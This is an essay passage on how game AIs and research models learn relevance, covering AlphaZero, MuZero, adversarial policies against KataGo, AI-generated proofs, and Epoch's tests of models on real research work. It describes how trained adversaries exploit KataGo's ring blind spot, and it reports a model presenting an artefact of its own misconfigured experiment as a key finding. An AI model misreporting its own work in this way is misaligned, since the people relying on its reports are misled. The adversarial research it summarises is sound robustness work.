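A program that maximizes only its chance of winning protects the group, while one that maximizes only its average margin takes the territory. A third program might score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, then add a small bonus for each point of average margin. Before the bonus, protecting the group is worth 0.98 and taking territory 0.92, a difference of 0.06. Taking territory gains 6.32 more points on average, so it becomes the better move if the bonus exceeds about 0.0095 per point. The weak group is in equal danger in all three cases, but the goal determines how much that danger should affect the next move.

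The difference also matters when a program is far behind, as KataGo was at the start of its games against Shin Jinseo. If every move leaves about a 1% chance of winning, a program that compares moves only by that chance can barely distinguish them. The expected score still distinguishes a move that leaves it 15 points behind from one that leaves it 18 behind. KataGo won the first game by gradually reducing Shin's lead. The difficulty of comparing moves by winning chance alone may partly explain AlphaGo's bad moves once it was losing its fourth game against Lee.

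AlphaZero received the same reward for a win however long it took, so it had no reason to prefer one way of winning to another. In one Stalemate=win game, White was clearly winning after 55 moves and had a strong check available, but AlphaZero chose a slower plan and gave checkmate on move 112. In Self-capture chess, it sometimes captured its own queen in a winning position, for no evident purpose. A human player would probably find both choices absurd, but neither reduced its reward.

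### MuZero and the rules of the game

AlphaZero's search relies on an exact simulator of the rules. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, replaces that simulator with a learned one. It matched AlphaZero's performance in chess, as Tomašev and colleagues note, and the method also worked on Atari video games.

MuZero learns three functions:

starting summary: s₀ = h(board)

effect of a move: sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

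judgement: (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

The first function, h, turns the current board into a list of numbers, s₀. The second, g, takes the current list and an imagined move, aₖ, and produces a new list. The third, f, turns a list into move probabilities, pₖ, and an estimate of the final result, vₖ. To look four moves ahead, MuZero applies g four times and then f, without working out the board after any move. In games that award points along the way, g also predicts the reward for each move.

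Training compares these predictions with what happened in real games and with the moves the search preferred. It doesn't require the network to reproduce the board from its list of numbers, so the list only needs to keep what helps predict good moves and results. Two positions that look different could have nearly the same list if the difference doesn't affect play. Training therefore rewards the program for separating relevant details from irrelevant ones.

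People still provide much of what MuZero uses. They choose how to represent the board and define the set of possible moves. An ordinary game program keeps track of the real games, supplies the legal moves in the current position, and ends each game when it is over. Most importantly, the rules still determine the result that MuZero learns to predict. In an Atari game, the reward comes from the scoring rules the designers wrote.

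MuZero therefore weakens one part of the objection, because it shows that a program can learn the consequences of moves well enough to play at a superhuman level without a simulator for looking ahead. It doesn't affect the point about the goal, because without a result to predict, nothing in its training would mark checkmate as better than any other position.

### One network for each game

AlphaZero used a separate network for each game. According to DeepMind, training took nine hours for chess, about 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. A network trained on one of these games cannot play another. The chess network takes in an eight-by-eight board with several types of piece, while the Go network takes in a 19-by-19 board with black and white stones. Their outputs also differ, so the chess network cannot represent most moves in Go.

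This shows that AlphaZero did not learn a general sense of what matters in board games. But because the formats are incompatible, it is weak evidence about how narrow the learned judgement is. A fairer test would move a trained network between two chess variants with the same board and pieces, and measure how much training this saves over starting from scratch.

People do not transfer much specific judgement between distant games either. A chess grandmaster who takes up Go must learn about territory and the life of groups like any other beginner. She may learn faster because she knows how to study and look ahead, and she can ask a teacher which of her habits no longer apply. AlphaZero's method also carries over between games, but nothing it learned in the first game helps it in the second.

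### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

The most revealing test changes only the opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, which they call adversaries, to beat KataGo by any legal means.

An adversary started from random settings and played against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo would have made it an ordinary Go player. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

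The first adversary exploited the scoring. Human players agree at the end to remove stones that cannot survive. The computer rules that KataGo used do not allow this, so a few hopeless stones can stop the territory around them from counting. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed as well, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while its pass could still change the outcome, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

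A second adversary, trained against the corrected program, exposed a much deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. A human can see that the ring is running out of liberties (adjacent empty points) in time to save it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

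This adversary won all 1,048 games against the corrected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo with 4,096 search trials per move, which is more than KataGo needs to be superhuman. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million trials per move, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, yet it can beat KataGo, which can beat any professional. It had learned which features matter against KataGo, and many of them are useless against anyone else. Human players also adapt to particular opponents, as Schut and colleagues point out, but this seldom weakens the rest of their game as much.

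People can also exploit the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and an expert though not a professional player, studied the adversary's games and learned the strategy without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the server KGS. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, a lead that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten FineArt, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai in the same way.

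The adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It was at a disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs. Pelrine, however, had learned a general idea from its games that he could use against several programs. Although people had used KataGo widely since 2019, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before their adversary did.

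### Why KataGo misses the ring

Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that its network judges a group's safety by a local method that fails on large groups. As with ladders, the network has to pass information about distant points from neighbour to neighbour. If a group forms a ring, that information could travel round it and back to its starting point. The network might then count the same liberties more than once, although this is only one way the method could fail.

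Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activations were similar in layer 25 but differed sharply in a few places in layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the network in those same places. This suggests that the mistake arises there, but doesn't show how.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's suggestion by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals, but it had the same weakness. An adversary adapted to it won 78% of games, and even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% against a version with less search.

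The layers that combine neighbouring points are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a more likely one. In self-play, both sides evaluate a ring the same way. If both rate it as safe, they will rarely try to capture it, so the training games contain few results that could correct the mistake. But almost all the strongest Go programs use self-play, so they can't be compared with an equally strong program trained in another way.

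### Attempts to defend against it

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its training games started from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. After researchers trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, the adversary began to win again with slightly different rings.

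Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough version of this defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. They tested the resulting KataGo against the final adversary and against others not used in the nine rounds.

| Defended program | Attack | Search trials per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
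| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final adversary's ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New adversary's ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New adversary's ring | 4,096 | 4% |

The "gift" is a separate weakness. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives a map of the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would not have helped KataGo.

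The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary in the last two rows did well against KataGo with a moderate amount of search, but almost always lost when KataGo searched eight times as much. Learning to beat a fixed adversary also took little computation. But another adversary could usually find a new version of the ring, often with a small fraction of the computation used to train the defended program.

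Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, using a varied population of opponents, or letting the program adapt while it is under attack. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well the programs of 2025 and 2026 would resist a new adversary. Nor does Shin's match in July 2026, because he won his two games with opening preparation and safe play. The weakness went unnoticed for years because KataGo was so strong in ordinary games.

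### A missing reason or an ordinary gap

These failures might mean that KataGo responds to features that usually accompany safety rather than to what makes a group safe. A large connected group generally has plenty of liberties or room to make eyes, so size usually indicates safety. But a ring can be large and connected while running out of both. If the network relies on these features, it will evaluate the ring as safe even though its simulator contains the exact rule for capturing it.

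Alternatively, KataGo might have the same kind of gaps every player has. Strong humans also miss things, including things that look obvious afterwards, and they have never faced a comparable test. Wang and colleagues used more than 2,000 days of GPU time to train an adversary against a version of KataGo that could not change. Nobody can play millions of games against an unchanging copy of Lee Sedol, so nobody knows what weaknesses such an adversary would find in him. A human who lost to a strange trap would also look out for it in the next game.

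KataGo kept losing to the same trick because it was a fixed opponent, but that does not explain its mistakes after it had trained on many rings. It learned to handle the rings it had seen but misjudged others to which the same reasoning applied. To people, the later rings looked only slightly different and were about as easy to defend against. A novice who learns to count a ring's liberties can do so regardless of its size or the stones inside it.

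This favours the first explanation, but only for this part of the game. KataGo evaluates the safety of ordinary groups extremely well, and its defences carried over to new rings to some extent when it had more time to search. Its mistake also seems to come mainly from the network that guides its search. A clearer test would train a program only on small rings and measure how well it handles larger ones as the variety of training examples increases. If a moderate variety were enough for it to handle rings of every size, KataGo's weakness would look more like an ordinary lack of experience.

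Either explanation supports the reply that a player can know the rules without knowing what is relevant. KataGo had the complete rules, under which the ring's liberties decided the game, but it had not learned in training that those liberties mattered.

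## Mathematics and research, where only part of success is fixed

Mathematicians are in much the same position as KataGo, because the rules of logic determine whether a proof is correct but not how to find one. But a mathematician can prove a theorem correctly and find that nobody has any use for it, whereas a win at Go counts whatever anyone thinks of the game. A computer can check the proof but not the theorem's importance, so mathematics lies between board games and most other research.

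### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, the statement looks roughly like this:

if a = 2m for some m, and b = 2n for some n, then a + b = 2k for some k

Lean starts with one goal, to produce a suitable k. The user replaces a and b with 2m and 2n, then proposes k = m + n. This leaves the goal 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which a standard arithmetic routine proves. When no goals remain, a small core program called the kernel checks the whole argument against the basic rules of logic and accepts or rejects it.

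Proving a theorem in Lean resembles playing a game. The remaining goals are the position, each step is a move, and the player wins when the kernel accepts a proof with no goals left. An AI system can make millions of attempts without anyone reading them, because the kernel rejects faulty proofs, even persuasive ones.

But the possible moves in mathematics are much more open than in Go. The classic proof that there are infinitely many primes takes any number n, multiplies together all the numbers from 1 to n, and adds 1. Dividing the result by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1, so the result's prime factors must all be larger than n. The theorem doesn't mention this product, so someone had to see that it was relevant without a list of legal moves to choose it from.

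In principle, a computer could list every possible text in order of length and check whether each one is a proof, so in that sense mathematics is still a small world. But with 100 symbols there are 10¹²⁰ texts of 60 characters, and many proofs run to hundreds of pages. A machine that finds a long proof must have been very selective about what to try.

The success signal is also harder to learn from than the result of a Go game. In self-play, every finished game has a winner, so even a beginner's games contain examples of winning. A program working on a hard theorem may fail a million times, and a nearly correct attempt gets the same final verdict as a hopeless one. Easier theorems can provide practice, but someone has to choose ones that are useful to learn from.

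### Correct and important

Lean accepts a proof that 1,847 + 2,306 = 4,153 as readily as a proof of a famous conjecture. It doesn't assess how important a theorem is or whether the method used to prove it could help with other problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, faced the same limit when it tested a chatbot on mathematics in 2025. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* lists three things the group's data could not measure: making interesting conjectures, generalising existing results, and applying techniques from one field to another, seemingly unrelated one.

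People also have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 by convention, so Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. A mathematician who overlooks this could prove a different theorem from the one they intended. Go's win condition doesn't need this check because the rules define the game, whereas a mathematician usually has an idea in mind before writing the formal statement.

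Without a formal check, even correctness can stay uncertain for some time, whereas the rules of Go determine the winner as soon as a game ends. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. *First Proof submissions* (2026) rates at least five as having a high chance of being correct and says several others were still under review. OpenAI had also thought its attempt at the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and further analysis by outsiders.

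### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made partial progress on about 9% of them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

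About 45% of the papers in the release come with computer-checkable proof code, which leaves about 400 without it, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project's blog about Lean. OpenAI warns in its notes that results without such code may contain errors, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. The company withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

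The problems were open ones in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so mathematicians had already decided that the answers were worth having. OpenAI then chose which problems to give the model. Much of a solution's importance therefore came from people, as the value of a winning move comes from the rules of Go.

The model had much more freedom in how to solve each problem. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that it mostly received a single prompt per problem. It had to find the intermediate results, choose which known theorems to use, and decide when to abandon an approach. Each of these choices is a judgement about relevance, and the options include objects that nobody has yet defined. Unlike AlphaZero, however, the model had presumably been trained on a great deal of human mathematics, so it started with human precedent. It might succeed by using an approach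 that mathematicians had missed, or by combining familiar methods more patiently than any person had.

Partial progress requires a different kind of choice, because someone must decide which weaker statement to prove. Suppose a problem asks whether something is true of every network of points and lines. A proof for all networks without triangles might be an advance, while a proof for networks with five points would probably be worthless. Lean would accept either proof. If the model picked the weaker statement itself, it made a small judgement about importance, although people had already chosen the original problem.

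Unlike the story of move 37, OpenAI's figures include failures. The company reported roughly how many problems the model attempted, and the model produced no published result for about nine in ten of them. The figures don't measure how difficult or important the solved problems were compared with the rest. The success rate would be the same whether the 372 solved problems were the most important on the list or the least.

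### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The proof that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026 concerns one question about matrix multiplication that computer scientists had worked on for decades. An n-by-n matrix is a square grid of numbers. Multiplying two of them by the method taught in school takes about n³ arithmetic operations, because each of the n² entries in the answer needs about n multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to the blocks of large matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

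Later researchers reduced it to about 2.37. It could not fall below 2, since the answer has n² entries and a program has to write down every one. Many researchers expected that the true value was 2. OpenAI's model proved that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Ignoring constant factors, which can be very large, the exponents give the following counts for matrices with 10,000 rows:

| Method or value | Exponent | Operations |
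|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Best known before October 2026 | 2.37 | 3 billion |
| Proved value | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| Value many expected | 2 | 100 million |

Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI published the faster method in October and that outside researchers have since re-proved it themselves. The November paper adds the proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean.

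The second half, the lower bound, is unlike anything a Go program produces. AlphaGo evaluates a move using the games and continuations it has tried, and an opponent may still find a reply it missed. A lower bound covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Testing methods could not establish it, so the model needed an argument about what all possible methods have in common.

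The result also went against what experts expected, as move 37 did. Surprise is weak evidence of a new idea here too, since a theorem can surprise experts even if its proof uses only familiar techniques. But the answer itself was new, and it changes what is worth doing next. A researcher who hoped to reach an exponent of 2.1 now knows that this is impossible. Although people chose the question, the model's answer made some of their other questions less important.

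### Kelly's prediction

In his 2019 essay for MIT Technology Review, Kelly called a machine that solved a famous mathematical problem "akin to AlphaGo and its variants: impressive, but nothing like Schoenberg". He contrasted clever proofs with the work of Srinivasa Ramanujan, Emmy Noether and Alexander Grothendieck, who introduced new forms of reasoning and convinced other mathematicians that these mattered.

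Kelly argued that a machine could not massively surpass people in mathematical creativity. He reasoned that proving something means proving it to someone, so an argument that even the best experts could not follow would not count as a proof, and a machine whose proof they could follow would not be so far ahead of them. He discussed the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked thousands of cases, too many for people to verify by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that accepting such a proof means trusting a computation that might contain errors.

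The first half of Kelly's argument is weak, because following a proof is much easier than finding it. Any mathematics student can follow the proof that there are infinitely many primes, but few would have invented it. Similarly, Go professionals could explain move 37 after seeing it, but they still lose to the programs. A machine could be far better than mathematicians at finding proofs even if they eventually understood every proof it found.

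Kelly did not consider one case that bears on the second half. OpenAI's AI has produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. In *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, Linford (2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed the Lean version, while the 1,147-page written proof remains unreleased. A formal check largely answers Tymoczko's worry, since Lean's kernel is small and others can rerun the check. So people can know that a proof is correct before the mathematical community has understood it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and it would help if those reviewers were independent of OpenAI.

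Kelly would probably reply that this reduces mathematics to "a single bit of information: yes or no", which he thinks has little value without the reasons behind it. This understates the value of correctness, because an engineer can use a theorem without following its proof, and given the exponent of 9/4, researchers can stop looking for 2.1 whether or not they understand why. But he is right that mathematicians want more from a proof than its result. They read proofs partly to find methods they can use elsewhere, and Lean doesn't check whether a proof contains any.

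*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the mathematicians who advise OpenAI as calling the October release "the beginning, not the completion". This fits Kelly's distinction, since even when a manuscript is correct, other people still have to simplify the argument, explain why it works and find out what else it can be used for.

Mathematicians' use of the proofs will be better evidence of new ideas than anyone's first impression. A method from one of these proofs matters beyond its original theorem if mathematicians use it to solve a problem it was not built for. This resembles the argument from adoption in Go, but it is less vulnerable to fashion, because a fashionable method that doesn't work will not produce a proof. Outside researchers have proved the faster matrix method again, which at least shows that people can understand the idea. A few weeks is too short to tell whether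 any of the results will reshape a field as Grothendieck's work did. Kelly's comparison with AlphaGo is therefore still reasonable for solving problems that others have posed, but his prediction that AI will go no further is untested.

### Research without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Someone drafting a report on AI chips has to decide which of 50 true statements belongs in the first paragraph, and no program can confirm the choice. Epoch AI has tested how well models handle such work by giving them tasks that its own staff do.

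Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first full round, from October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help. Epoch scored the results against the criteria it would use for an employee, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

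Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met mainly the easier criteria. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that needed judgement. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the test leaves out some work that models could already do.

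One failure was directly about relevance. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It presented this as a key finding about what the models could do. The number was accurate, but it resulted from a mistake in the experiment, and a competent researcher would have raised the limit and rerun the test.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six newer models in November, and none met the standard for employees on any task. In hand grading, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled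 to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

That last weakness makes the others harder to fix. AlphaZero could also overrate its own moves, but it then lost games, and the losses corrected its estimates. A model that overrates its own report gets no such correction unless someone else reads the report. If developers used the model's judgement as the training reward, they might train it to write more of what it already rated highly.

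### Missing skill, feedback or stakes

The Epoch results could have several explanations. The models might lack the skill to tell which findings matter, or they might never have had enough good feedback to learn it. Or they might not care whether the work is good, since they lose nothing if it is bad.

A task with a measurable score helps separate these explanations. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which models had to discover a new way of training AI systems. The target was the improvement achieved by a method in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper the models had never seen. The models could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, yet their best efforts reached only 15% of that improvement. They fell short despite having feedback, which points to missing skill.

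But a few thousand dollars' worth of experiments provides very little feedback compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose a method that had worked, and most human researchers given the same task would probably not have found it either. Other evidence is more favourable. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites an analysis by P-Zero that puts AI above a human expert baseline for taste in AI research experiments.

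Hall and Myers ran their own test in political science, where judgements of quality are less settled. They gave 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics. They then asked each model 15 times to propose studies of cause and effect in that field. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which study design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important.

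GPT-4 had beaten Snyder on design only 9% of the time, but nearly all the 2026 models did better than he did. Even the newest models mostly lost to him on the importance of the question. Design has a fairly clear standard, since political scientists broadly agree that comparing states that adopted a policy with states that didn't can confuse cause and effect. The newest models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected.

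The human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, so Hall and Myers wonder whether the models lack taste or whether the field has no clear standard of importance for them to aim at. Complete disagreement can't fully explain the result, because the models would have won about half of the comparisons if every grader had chosen at random, and they won fewer. The graders must have shared some preference, even if it was weak or came mainly from the AI graders. Snyder also had an advantage, because his entries were highly cited papers and the models' entries were ordinary, unselected attempts.

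A much larger experiment shows a similar split between checking and choosing. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint in which 936 AI agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote studies and reviewed each other's work for 12 weeks. People provided the research topics, hardware and budgets. Most of the studies were about small language models, so an agent could check whether a result was correct by running the code, but this did not show whether anyone needed the result. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas.

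Models are strongest where a checker or an agreed standard exists, and weakest where people disagree or take years to decide what was important. This pattern suggests that much of the failure comes from missing feedback, which leaves models without the skill they need. InnovationEval shows that a score alone is not enough, at least when each trial is expensive.

Missing stakes are harder to rule out, because none of these studies varied what a model stood to gain or lose, but two results suggest that at least some of the improvement doesn't require stakes. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than Fable 5.1 had a few weeks earlier, and nothing suggests that the newer model had more to lose. The gain is only a rough measure, because the tasks or the grading may have changed between rounds. In the first laboratory of Maier's 936 agents, 20 of 62 publicly corrected their own claims before publication,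 although nobody had required it.

A new employee who reported a faulty setting as a discovery would probably be embarrassed and check more carefully next time. Embarrassment gives the employee something to lose, but the employee also learns from a colleague what went wrong and remembers it. GPT-6 Astra had only one attempt, and no colleague explained its mistake. To separate the effect of feedback from that of having something to lose, Epoch could explain the mistake to the model, let it keep a record of the explanation, and give it a different experiment with a similar flaw. If the model then caught the flaw, feedback alone would have been enough in that case.
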